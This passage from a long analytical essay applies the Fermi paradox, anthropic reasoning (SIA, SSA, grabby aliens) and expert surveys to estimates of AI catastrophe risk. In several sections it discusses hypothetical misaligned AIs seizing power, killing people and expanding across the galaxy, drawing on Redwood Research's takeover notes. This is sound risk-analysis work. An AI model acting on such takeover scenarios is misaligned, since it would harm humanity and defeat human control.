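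The bottom row is an exception to the rule that the silence is no evidence about AI if civilizations are rare. If rare life and rare expansion have a common cause, evidence that life is rare is also evidence that expansion is rare, even if nobody else ever had the chance to expand, so it lowers both a and m. The rule holds only for people who treat what civilizations do as independent of how many there are. Independence seems the more reasonable assumption for AI, since the chemistry that starts life has no obvious connection with whether engineers can control the machines they build four billion years later.

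### Averaging the two cases

We don't know whether civilizations are common or rare, so we have to consider both cases. Because the silence is much less likely if they are common, it should lower the weight we give that case.

A commenter under *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a post on LessWrong, worked through an example with four possibilities. Before looking at the sky, the commenter supposed, you might think it 20% likely that intelligence is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible, 5% that it arises often and destroys itself, and 70% that it is rare. An empty sky rules out the first possibility. Dividing the other three by the remaining 80% gives:

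| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Common and visible | 20% | 0% |
| Common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% |
| Common but self-destructive | 5% | 6.25% |
| Rare | 70% | 87.5% |

Of the 20 points that "common and visible" loses, 17.5 go to "rare". Only 1.25 go to the possibility that should frighten us, that civilizations always destroy themselves. Both explain the silence perfectly well, but rarity started out fourteen times as likely.

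The five-share prior can show what happens to AI risk in particular. Give even odds to two cases: either we had no predecessors, or we had n of them and would have seen any that expanded. With no predecessors, silence is certain. With n, we average (1 − s)ⁿ over the prior, whose density for s is 12s(1 − s)²:

P(silence | n) = ∫ 12s(1 − s)²⁺ⁿ ds = 12 / ((n + 3)(n + 4)).

This is also the new odds in favour of the common case, since the two cases began equally likely. The overall value of m is the average of 0.20, from the rare case, and 1/(5 + n), from the common case, weighted by their new probabilities. For n = 3, the odds are 12/42, so the probability of the common case falls from 50% to 22%, and m is 0.78 × 0.20 + 0.22 × 0.125, or 0.183.

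| Predecessors in the common case (n) | Chance of silence in that case | Chance of that case afterwards | m in that case | m overall | AI catastrophe overall (m + u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 37.5% | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.396 |
| 3 | 29% | 22% | 0.125 | 0.183 | 0.394 |
| 10 | 6.6% | 6.2% | 0.067 | 0.192 | 0.397 |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.0095 | 0.1998 | 0.3999 |

If we knew that there had been a hundred predecessors, the silence would make expansionary misaligned AI 21 times less likely, but if we thought there was only an even chance that they had existed, it would lower m by about a tenth of one percent. The more civilizations we suppose there were, the more we would learn about AI from their silence, but the harder it is to believe that they existed. With even odds, m falls most at n = 3, and the total risk from AI never falls by more than about a sixtieth.

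The silence lowers m by a large amount only if you start out very sure of the common case. If you are 90% sure that there were ten predecessors, m falls to 0.15. If you are 99% sure that there were a hundred, it falls only to 0.18, and you would have to be 99.9% sure to halve it. With ten billion, as in the example of an easy early path, the odds for the common case would have to start at about 8 × 10¹⁸ to one for the two cases to be equally likely after the silence.

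These figures are so extreme partly because the five-share prior gives almost no weight to causes that stop almost every civilization. In the commenter's example, the probability of the common case can't fall below 12.5%, because civilizations that are always invisible or always destroy themselves leave an empty sky however many there are. Someone who takes such causes seriously should keep some belief in the common case. But the empty sky raises the probability of each such cause by the same proportion as it raises the probability of rarity, a quarter in that example, so a cause that seemed unlikely compared with rarity still does.

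We can also replace the even odds with the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues chose. If we would have noticed any expansion within the galaxy, the chance that the expected number of civilizations is below one rises from 44% to about 99%, but m only falls from 0.20 to 0.1995. m changes so little because the model assigns little probability to the middle range, where civilizations are common enough for silence to be informative but not so common that silence would be implausible.

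### Whether we may assume that we are typical

Some people would reject even odds because they assume civilizations like ours are common. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* relies on this assumption to argue against worrying about AI, and bases it on Copernicanism, the rule of thumb that humanity is not special. The paper also rejects fast expansion as an explanation for the silence, because fast expanders from our local group of galaxies would have reached us long ago.

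The commenter's example shows how much the conclusion can depend on this premise. Suppose a Copernican cuts "rare" from 70% to 5% and keeps the other three possibilities in the same proportions. "Common but self-destructive" then starts at 16% and rises to 43% after accounting for the silence, while "rare" ends at only 14%. This person should expect something to stop us, but should think it unlikely to be expansionary AI.

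A critic in the comments accused the post of cherry-picking. The post counts the absence of other civilizations' AIs as evidence against dangerous AI, but does not count the absence of the civilizations themselves as evidence against its premise that other star systems are like ours. The critic then used that premise to argue for the opposite conclusion. Among 10²² stars there must have been many civilizations, and some surely wanted to expand. None of them got here, so something probably destroys civilizations, and AI is a strong candidate. That argument is unsound because an AI that destroyed its makers would tend to expand as well. The critic thought the post's argument was equally unsound, and concluded that other star systems are not like ours. We can reasonably assume that they are until we have evidence against it, and a sky with no sign of other civilizations is such evidence.

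The post's author replied that if we alone got through the filter, we are very unusual, and we should ask why. This is a fair question, but if the hard part was the origin of life or some later step in evolution, the answer is ordinary, because only planets that got past that step have anyone on them to ask.

For the same reason, Copernicanism is a poor guide to this question. Kipping and Lewis point out that before anyone had observed other planets, the principle would have suggested that most of them have liquid water on their surfaces, as Earth does, which turned out to be false. We need water, so we were bound to find ourselves on a planet that has it, however unusual such planets are. The principle works much better for planets like Neptune, which had no significant influence on Earth's development. It would have been right to infer from Neptune and Uranus that such planets are common.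 The steps that lead to a civilization are like water, because we could not have been on a planet where they did not happen.

Copernicanism therefore can't justify cutting the probability that civilizations are rare from 70% to 5%. Finding a second, independent origin of life in our solar system could come much closer to justifying that cut, because we would exist whether or not life had started a second time.

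## Whether our own existence shows that civilizations are common

Some philosophers think our own existence is already strong evidence that civilizations are common, even without the discovery of a second origin of life. If they are right, the possibility that civilizations are rare deserves much less weight than it had in the previous section, and the silence is stronger evidence against expanding AI. Their argument depends on the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a disputed rule that raises a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of observers in our situation it implies.

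### Ten rooms or a thousand

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you wake up in one of the rooms without seeing its number. Tails puts a hundred times as many people in your situation, so under SIA you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Then you learn that you are in room 7. Both outcomes put exactly one person there, so your odds go back to even.

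The main rival is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. Someone would have woken up whether the coin landed heads or tails, so waking up is no evidence either way and the odds start even. But your chance of being in room 7 was one in ten on heads and one in a thousand on tails, so seeing the room number makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

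Both rules have strange consequences. SIA makes you almost certain of tails just because you woke up, while SSA makes you almost certain of heads because your room number is low. SSA's reasoning also leads to the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably end soon because our place in the order of human births would be surprisingly early if trillions of people were still to come. SSA also requires a reference class, the group from which you treat yourself as a random pick, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

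If we replace rooms with civilizations, SIA favours a universe with many of them. The post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises and then withdraws the objection that the number of other inhabited planets makes no difference to us, because only Earth has our exact history. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth, and that life starts on one of them under one hypothesis and on all four under another. Earth then has a one-in-four chance of having life under the first hypothesis and is certain to have it under the second, so our existence favours common life by four to one.

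Brewer and colleagues accept that step but then multiply the chance that a particular observer exists by the chance of being that observer rather than another. If we treat each inhabited planet as one observer, this gives ¼ × 1 for the first hypothesis and 1 × ¼ for the second, so our existence favours neither. On this view, we have no reason to change the averages in the previous section.

### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

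Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, combined SIA with the Great Filter some months before the exchange with Hanson about AI. She compares three possible worlds, each with three planets. In every world, one planet reaches expansion. The other two stop before life begins in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and after reaching our stage in the third. The worlds therefore have one, one and three planets at our stage. If they start out equally likely, SIA raises the probability of the late-filter world from a third to 60%.

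With realistic numbers of planets, the effect is enormous. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, quotes Grace's example of someone who gives a one in a billion chance that half of the filter is ahead of us, and otherwise expects at most one factor of ten ahead. In Hanson's illustration, the filter is 22 factors of ten. If eleven of them are ahead of us instead of one, there are 10¹⁰ times as many civilizations at our stage, which turns the one in a billion chance into odds of about ten to one in favour.

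Hanson adopted SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument. In *Very Bad News* he accepted that SIA implies doom anyway, and he drastically raised his estimate of existential risk.

Stuart Armstrong also accepted the argument at first, but then raised two objections in *SIA won't doom you*. The first is that we know roughly how old the universe is, so we should count only civilizations that reach our level at about the same time as we did. The second is that the result depends on the prior. Armstrong describes two early-filter worlds and two late-filter worlds. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our level as the other. If all four worlds start out equally likely, SIA doubles the weight of one world in each pair, so the odds of a late filter stay even. With a different prior, the chance of an early filter rises from 10% to 12%.

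Grace replied that the early-filter worlds match the late-filter ones only because Armstrong made them larger, and that adjusting the alternatives this way would let someone avoid learning from almost any evidence. This objection seems right if we have no reason to expect early filters in larger worlds. Armstrong still expected SIA to raise the chance of doom slightly, but wanted someone to do the calculation with reasonable priors.

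### Olson and Ord's calculation

Olson and Ord do such a calculation, counting only civilizations that appear when we did. Their prior on how often human-stage civilizations arise is log-uniform over an enormous range. They treat this rate as independent of the share s of civilizations that expand and of their expansion speed v.

Let C be the expected number of human-stage civilizations in our past light cone if none had prevented others from arising. We would then expect Cs expansions, of which Csv³ would have reached us by now.

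1. The number of observers in our situation is proportional to C × exp(−Csv³), because C sets how many civilizations arise in unoccupied space and the exponential is the fraction of space that is still unoccupied.
2. The log-uniform prior gives each value of C a density proportional to 1/C. Multiplying the two cancels the C in front and leaves exp(−Csv³).
3. Adding this up over all values of C gives ∫ exp(−Csv³) dC = 1/(sv³).

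Under SIA, civilizations are probably about as common as they can be without expanding ones having filled most of space. If s is ten times smaller, ten times as many civilizations fit under that limit, so there are ten times as many observers in our position. SIA therefore changes the prior for s from P(s) to P(s)/s. It similarly changes the prior for v from P(v) to P(v)/v³. Each new prior is rescaled to add up to one.

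One might expect a survey of the sky that finds no expansions to lower s further. It does not. If the survey would catch a fraction f of the visible expansions, the earlier formula puts the probability of finding none at exp(−fCs(1 − v³)). Including this in step 2 changes the total in step 3 to

1 / (s × [v³ + f(1 − v³)]).

The factor 1/s remains, and everything else is the same for every s. A survey that finds nothing lowers our estimate of how many expansions there have been, and we can account for this by lowering C by the same proportion for every s. For someone who accepts SIA and these priors, the evidence about s therefore comes from our having arisen in unoccupied space, and better telescopes would add nothing to it unless they changed our minds about the priors.

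The survey does change the estimate of speed. Suppose you think it equally likely that the maximum practical speed is 10% or 90% of light speed. Before any survey, SIA makes the lower speed 729 times as likely as the higher one. A survey that would have detected just 2% of the visible expansions reduces that ratio to about 35 to one, and a perfect survey would bring it back to even odds.

Olson and Ord regard the preference for low speeds as a test of SIA. They would expect Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send spacecraft to the stars at a fifth of light speed, to run into difficulties. If much faster travel turned out to be practical, they would also trust the pessimistic result for s less. The test is weak at present, because most engineers would expect difficulties even without SIA.

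### Every shared danger gets worse

A civilization must get past many obstacles to expand. Olson and Ord write s as the product of the independent chances of getting past each one, and show that SIA divides the prior for each chance by the chance itself. Suppose there are two obstacles, and the chance of getting past each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. For each obstacle, the average chance is 50% before the adjustment and 18% after it. We therefore can't explain a low s entirely by something harmless, such as a lack of interest in travel, because the same adjustment also lowers our estimate of the chance of getting past the deadly obstacles.

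But this holds only for obstacles that every human-stage civilization faces. A danger unique to Earth has no effect on how many other civilizations there are, so SIA gives us no reason to fear it more. SIA also doesn't change our estimate for an obstacle whose difficulty we already know exactly.

The pessimism would end once we began to expand. Someone who learned of the expansion would multiply the probability of each value of s by s, which exactly cancels the division by s. The same would be true if a misaligned AI had launched the probes after getting rid of us.

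### What SIA does to the risk from AI

Olson and Ord do not apply their result to AI, but we can do so by splitting s into its two parts, a and m. SIA, like the silence, lowers both in the same proportion if our view of the split does not depend on s. An expanding AI takes up space where later civilizations could have arisen, whether or not it is aligned. Quiet AI failures leave that space free, so SIA raises u.

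In the five-share prior, the density of s is proportional to s(1 − s)². Dividing by s leaves (1 − s)², which lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.25. The table also gives the results for the earlier optimist and pessimist, again assuming their priors carry as much weight as five observed civilizations.

| | s | m | u | AI catastrophe (m + u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal shares, before | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
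| Five equal shares, after | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Optimist, before | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Optimist, after | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Pessimist, before | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Pessimist, after | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

With five equal shares, SIA has the same effect on these averages as learning that exactly three earlier civilizations failed to expand. It lowers m by 0.075, more than four times the largest drop we found when we averaged the common and rare cases at even odds. The total risk from AI still changes little, and for the optimist it rises slightly.

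The shift can be much larger for someone who takes very small values of s seriously. The new average of s is one divided by the old average of 1/s, and a few tiny values of s can dominate the average of 1/s. With a log-uniform prior for s between one in ten billion and one, SIA lowers the average of s from 4.3% to about two in a billion. If we keep the even splits within the expanding and non-expanding outcomes, the probability of expansionary misaligned AI falls to almost zero, but the total risk from AI only falls from 34% to 33%.

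As with the silence, a cause that seems unlikely can become the most probable one. Suppose you give 99% to the five-share prior and 1% to some unknown cause that lets only one civilization in a million expand. The adjustment raises the probability of the unknown cause to 99.96%. This effect has a limit. Once s is so small that our region would be empty even with the highest plausible number of civilizations, reducing s further doesn't allow for more observers.

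The same reasoning strongly favours the idea that machines cannot travel between the stars, since civilizations could then be as common as biology allows without interfering with each other. That would do little to reassure anyone worried about AI, because all of m would move to u, and a would move to h. In the five-share example, the total risk from AI would be 0.40, the same as before we considered the silence or SIA.

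Rejecting SIA doesn't necessarily remove the case for a late filter. Grace's thesis, summarized in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, finds that SSA can also favour one, depending on the reference class. Members of expanding civilizations would vastly outnumber people like us, so if the class includes them, the fact that we are at such an early stage suggests that few civilizations expand.

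For AI, the answer then depends on whether the reference class includes the machines. If it does, SSA lowers both a and m, much as SIA does. If it does not, only aligned expansion fills the universe with observers, so SSA lowers only a. In the five-share example, the other four shares then rise to nearly 0.25 each and the risk from AI rises to nearly 0.50, even before we account for the silence of the sky. Brewer and colleagues think the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough, but here it determines whether the risk from AI rises or falls.

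### How common expanding civilizations would be

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours common civilizations, while the silence limits how many can have expanded near us, so together they give a fairly definite estimate. Lukas Finnveden calculated in 2019 that expansions from about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets could have reached us by now at 80% of light speed. Under SIA, the median chance that such a planet produces an expanding civilization is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so we should expect about 0.7 expansions from all of them. We would then be somewhat lucky to have found our galaxy empty. On average, an expansion from Earth would reach only about 5% of the space within its range before other civilizations did.

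This is an estimate of how common expanding civilizations are. It does not establish how many others fail for each one that succeeds, because Finnveden assumed that at least one in 10,000 human-stage civilizations expands and excluded more extreme late filters.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), Hanson and three co-authors also concluded that expanding civilizations are fairly common, but they started from the puzzle of why humans arrived so early. Small red stars can last for trillions of years, so if planets around them can support life, most civilizations should arise in the distant future. The paper explains our early arrival by supposing that "grabby" civilizations, which expand and visibly change what they control, will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must be early.

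Tristan Cook extended their model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which compares the rules for reasoning from our existence. Under SIA, Cook finds it almost certain that there will be many grabby civilizations in the region we could ever reach. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, about 2.5% of civilizations like ours become grabby. Grabby civilizations already control 22% of the observable universe in that world, but the first would typically become visible from Earth only in about 1.5 billion years.

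Under SSA, with a reference class limited to civilizations that have not expanded, Cook reaches the opposite conclusion and is about 85% confident there will be no others in that region. This contradicts Hanson and his co-authors, who implicitly used the same rule. The difference depends heavily on whether planets around red stars are habitable. If they are not, our arrival was not especially early, so there is less need for grabby civilizations to explain it.

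### Simulated observers

Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts SIA for the sake of argument and applies it more widely. Grace assumes that observers at our stage exist only on planets that have not yet been filtered. But an expanding civilization could run computer simulations of civilizations like ours, and the people inside would observe the same things we do. Cook calculates that a civilization controlling our supercluster of galaxies could use 10⁻¹⁷ of its resources for one second to simulate as many observers as our whole history will contain.

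Worlds with many young civilizations and no expansion contain none of these simulated people. If expansion produces a trillion times as many observers in our apparent position as those worlds would, SIA favours expansion by a trillion to one. We might doubt that anyone would run such simulations, or that the people in them would be conscious, but Xu points out that these doubts don't help a supporter of the late-filter argument. That argument already favours a hypothesis with a one in a billion chance because the hypothesis implies more observers.

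Cook finds that if each expanding civilization runs a fixed number of simulations, the number of observers like us is proportional to s times the number of civilizations like ours in unoccupied space. In Olson and Ord's calculation, this extra factor of s exactly cancels the 1/s and leaves P(s) unchanged. The five-share averages then return to 0.20 for m and 0.40 for the total risk from AI.

This assumes that aligned and misaligned expanders run equally many simulations. If only aligned ones ran them, perhaps out of interest in their ancestors, m would fall to 0.13 and the total to 0.33. If only misaligned AIs ran them, m would rise to 0.27 and the total to 0.47. Cook suggests that expanders might run simulations to learn about the values of other civilizations before meeting them, a motive that would apply to almost any expander.

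The reply does not remove the late-filter argument for someone who is sure we are not in a simulation, because that person has to leave simulated people out of the count, which brings back the 1/s. Someone who thinks we are simulated has a different reason for pessimism. Simulating one planet takes far less computation than simulating a settled galaxy, so most simulations of civilizations like ours would presumably stop before any expansion. But that would be evidence about the plans of whoever runs the simulation, not about how often civilizations outside it lose control of AI.

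### The presumptuous philosopher

Many people see conclusions like these as a reason to reject SIA. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true.

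*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* seriously makes this kind of argument. If life can spread from one star to another, it will reach billions of planets even if it rarely starts, so SIA favours a universe where this has happened. The paper infers that our galaxy should have many planets with life, and that either the filter is ahead of us or civilizations are hiding nearby. *Against Self-Location* (2024) objects to drawing any conclusions about physics from probabilities about which observer one is. It argues that no way of assigning these probabilities is rationally compelling, so the philosopher's inference would be presumptuous under SSA as well.

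A supporter of SIA can fairly reply that the coin-toss example gives us equally good reason to distrust SSA, but this only shows that both rules have a problem. We would hesitate to cancel a physics experiment because of SIA, and we should hesitate just as much to use it to overrule what biologists and astronomers learn about how common life is.

Xu and Shulman prefer an approach like Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which doesn't assign each world a probability given that we exist. Civilizations in the same position as ours will make the same decisions, so we should choose as if deciding for all of them. A world with more such civilizations can then matter more to a decision without being more probable.

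Suppose that s, the chance that a civilization like ours expands to the stars, is either one in two or one in 2,000, and that we care about the total amount of good in the long-term future. The lower value allows a thousand times as many civilizations to face our decision, but each is a thousand times less likely to expand. These effects cancel, so the decision should depend on how likely we thought each value was to begin with. They don't cancel for someone who cares mainly about the people alive now in each of those civilizations, because a quiet catastrophe would harm those people just as much however small their chance of expanding. That person should give more weight to the world where almost no civilizations expand, and so to preventing quiet failures, including those caused by AI.

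## Which estimates of AI risk change

A published estimate of AI risk may measure the chance that AI kills everyone, that it takes control and lets people live, or that it causes a disaster most people survive. The silence affects each of these estimates differently, so we have to check which kind we have before adjusting it.

### What people have estimated

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord, who later worked with Olson on intergalactic expansion, estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten and from engineered pandemics at about three in a hundred, so AI made up about 60% of the total risk.

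AI researchers gave lower figures in 2023. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of them, and its *FAQ* reports a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or something similar in three versions of the question, and 10% in a fourth. One version combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, criticizes that framing.

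The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest figures, from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 if it progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

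In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk field was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The group probably leans towards high estimates, because people who think these risks are small seldom work in the field.

| Quantity | Published estimates |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (m + u, and often more) | Ord 10%; AI researchers 5%; Forecasting Research Institute experts 2% or 10% |
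| Chance that the AI then expands | None in these surveys |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Ord 17%; existential-risk specialists 25%; Forecasting Research Institute experts 15% with rapid progress |
| AI's share of all catastrophes | Ord 60%; Forecasting Research Institute experts 30% or 67% |

One very different figure doesn't belong in any of these rows. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London team asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This measures which concerns come first for researchers, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could put extinction at 5% and still worry more about criminals using AI next year.

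The estimates in the table fit our five outcomes only loosely. The 2026 survey would count a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. But the survivors could rebuild and expand a few centuries later, which would put our civilization in a. The survey would not count an AI that seized power, killed few people and filled the galaxy, though that outcome belongs to m. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) also counts disasters in which people never lose control of the AI. A dictator with an obedient AI could ruin the future for everyone else, and from a distance the result would look like a or h.

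Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* comes closest to filling the missing row. In it, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, considers what would happen after misaligned AIs had seized effectively all power. He guesses that, on average, about half of the people alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. Much of the danger comes from industrial expansion, which could boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. But he thinks that sparing us would delay the AIs by less than a year, probably by less than a month, and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about us even slightly might therefore spare us.

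Greenblatt mentions that AIs might not want to expand quickly, without saying how likely this is, but adds that if several AIs held power and some wanted to expand, they would do so unless the others coordinated or fought to prevent it. He therefore seems to think expansion is the normal result of a takeover, including the three in four takeovers that some people survive. On his view, an estimate of extinction alone would leave out most of m. Levin disagrees about how many people would die, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back before industry killed them by accident. Their disagreement doesn't affect what the silence implies, since an AI can expand in both cases.

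### How far the silence could move each estimate

To show why the missing row matters, we can use the experts' medians for rapid progress and treat every catastrophe as permanent. AI catastrophe then has a probability of 10% and non-AI catastrophe 5%. Subtracting medians from two different questions isn't strictly valid, but this is only an illustration. We assign 50% to a and 35% to h. If civilizations are so common that the silence rules out all expansion, the result depends on r, the chance that an AI that causes a catastrophe goes on to expand.

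| | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the silence | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| After, if r = 90% | 2% | 15% | 17% |
| After, if r = 50% | 11% | 22% | 50% |
| After, if r = 10% | 18% | 29% | 64% |

Two experts who both answered 10% could end up at 2% and 18%. One more survey question, about what the AI would do next, could show which way each of them should move. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* would presumably reject the bottom row, because a low r requires AIs to stop growing somewhere between today's level and the point where we could see them. The paper says only magic would make them do that.

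AI's share falls in every row, but when *r* is 10% it falls by only three percentage points. The risk from all causes stays about the same or rises, because *a* disappears along with *m*.

These are the largest changes possible from these starting numbers. If we give even odds to having had no predecessors, and give the starting beliefs as much weight as the uniform prior, the 10% moves by at most about half a percentage point in either direction, however many predecessors we suppose in the other case. The chance that a catastrophic AI expands is slightly more sensitive. In the five-share example, averaging over the two cases lowers it from 50% to about 46%.

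The form of a survey question can change estimates far more than this. In a 2023 study from the institute behind the 2026 survey, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the answer had to be given as "one in X", the median was about one in 15 million.

Estimates of existential risk also count a permanent loss of our prospects, even if nobody dies. If staying on one planet forever is such a loss, h belongs in the total, and existential risk in our example starts at 50%. It would rise to nearly 100% if civilizations were common enough, because the silence would then rule out a, the only outcome that isn't a catastrophe. With even odds and r at 50%, it would rise to 53% at most.

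### What Lewis and a critic each get right

In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis takes the silence as evidence that AI makes up a smaller proportion of existential risk. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter argued that the silence counts about equally against futures in which we build friendly AI, build unfriendly AI, or settle the stars without any AI of that kind. The commenter concluded that mixing up the Fermi paradox with questions about AI risk isn't very helpful.

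These arguments are compatible, because the commenter compares m with a and Lewis compares m with x. In the example with r at 50%, a starts at 50% and m, u and x start at 5% each. After ten silent civilizations, a is about 17% and m about 1.7%, so the odds between them are still ten to one, as the commenter expected. But x has risen to 9%. As Lewis argued, expansionary AI is now much less likely than a non-AI catastrophe, and AI's share of all catastrophes has fallen from 67% to 54%. Even so, the total risk from AI has risen slightly, from 10% to 10.7%.

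If civilizations are common, the silence of the sky matters to anyone dividing money between AI risk and pandemic risk, so the commenter is wrong to say it has no useful bearing on AI risk. If civilizations are rare, the commenter is close to right, and Lewis's evidence isn't substantial.

Another participant in that discussion expected unfriendly AI to be easier to see, because a friendly one would spare planets with life. Others replied that few planets have life, so sparing them would barely slow the expansion. A more careful version of the argument was that evolution might favour values like restraint and respect for others' territory, which AI with randomly chosen goals would rarely have. But if both kinds of AI nearly always consume galaxies, the silence is only very slightly stronger evidence against misaligned AI than against aligned AI.

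### Two dangers of which only one can be real

Lewis also noticed that it is hard to believe in both a late filter and expansionary AI. Miller concludes that if we nevertheless have good evidence for both, we should possibly be more optimistic about our long-term survival than if we had good evidence for only one.

Some invented numbers (not Miller's) show how this could happen. Before any experts are heard, the probability of an AI takeover is 20%, of a late filter 20%, and of neither 60%. The experts' method has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case they warn of a danger exactly when it is real. Otherwise the method is worthless, and they have an independent 50% chance of warning of each danger, whether or not it is real.

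If they warn only of AI, the probability that one of the two dangers is real rises from 40% to 67%. If they warn of both, at least one warning is false, so the method must be worthless and the probability goes back to 40%.

But the result depends on the warnings sharing a source of error. Suppose instead that a different group of experts studies each danger, and that each group warns 90% of the time when its danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, independently of the other group.

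| Warnings | One shared method | Two independent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neither danger | 12% | 9% |
| AI only | 67% | 51% |
| Both dangers | 40% | 67% |

The figures are the probability that one of the two dangers is real. If the groups are independent, a second warning raises this probability, because at least one group is still wrong but it is now less likely that both are.

The case for worrying about AI comes mostly from computer science, while the strongest evidence for a late filter would come from biology, such as a second origin of life on Mars. It's hard to see how one mistake could produce both sets of evidence. A shared error is more plausible when the same people, drawn to gloomy arguments, believe in both dangers. We also don't currently have convincing evidence for a late filter, so our situation differs somewhat from Miller's.

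If we had independent and convincing evidence for both dangers, we should seriously consider quiet AI failure before concluding that one of the warnings is wrong, because quiet failure would make both true.

### How much we resemble other civilizations

Even if civilizations are common, what happened to them is evidence about us only to the extent that they were like us. A long-lived, solitary species might never have rival companies racing to build AI. A planet with a single government could spend a century testing a system that we would release within months. Another species might learn to copy its own brains before it could write software, and so never build an AI with a mind completely unlike its own.

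Differences like these mostly affect t, the chance that a civilization suffers an AI catastrophe at all. The chance that the AI then expands, r, depends more on things that are the same everywhere, such as the distances between stars, the energy a probe needs and how useful more matter is for almost any goal. The silence should therefore be better evidence about r than about t.

In the earlier example, someone unsure of both t and r put each at 0.30 after ten silent civilizations. If this person decides that our t is unrelated to other civilizations' t, their estimate of our t returns to 0.50, while r stays at 0.30. The chance of expansionary misaligned AI is then 0.15 and the chance of quiet AI failure is 0.35. These add up to 0.50, the same total as before the person considered the silence.

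We also have evidence about our own AI, which we can roughly compare with the silence by how much each changes the odds. In the five-share example, the silence of ten civilizations divides the odds of expansionary misaligned AI by 3.5. If we average over the common and rare cases at even odds, the silence divides them by at most about 1.11. A worrying laboratory result that was twice as likely in a world heading for expansionary AI as in any other would outweigh the averaged silence several times over. Two such results would outweigh the silence of ten civilizations, even if we knew those civilizations had existed.

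The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and by 2030 we will know which we have had. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to faster progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt. Anything we learn about other planets in the next few years seems unlikely to change these forecasts as much.

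A paper co-written by the philosopher John Hawthorne reduces the case for AI risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. We can study both by looking at the systems we are building. If civilizations are common, the silence of the sky is also evidence against one of the happier ways the second premise could be false, in which people keep control of very powerful AI and use it to settle the galaxy.

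### Precautions that many others must have tried

The best response to AI risk therefore changes much less than one might expect from the conditional figures. Someone who had split money equally between preventing expansionary takeovers and preventing quiet failures could move a few percent of it to the latter. Even that may be unnecessary, since much of the work, such as finding out whether an AI can be trusted before giving it control of anything important, protects against both.

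The silence of the sky has little bearing on other priorities. The 59 specialists mentioned earlier most wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. A dictatorship that settled the galaxy would be as visible as a democracy that did, so the silence is not evidence for one over the other.

Someone who still believes in a late filter faces a stranger problem, which Carl Shulman described in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). He begins with an old story in which Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see the man in Damascus, because he had foreseen the escape and knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

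In the same way, if almost every civilization like ours fails to reach the stars, then almost none of them adopts a plan that works. The fact that we have adopted a particular plan is therefore strong evidence that it will fail. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that adopt some precaution. Those that adopt it and then expand can't outnumber all those that expand, so

chance of expanding with the precaution ≤ s/f.

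If one civilization in a million expands and one in ten takes a given precaution, those that take it have at most a one in 100,000 chance of expanding. A precaution can offer an even chance only if no more than one civilization in 500,000 takes it. Any civilization with telescopes and some arithmetic can work out that there may be a filter, which weakens Hanson's hope that knowing about the filter would help us get past it. The same problem applies to being careful with AI, which other civilizations could also think of. Shulman concludes that we would need good reason to think both that our plan would work and that it was highly unusual, for instance because only a bizarre fluke had made it possible.

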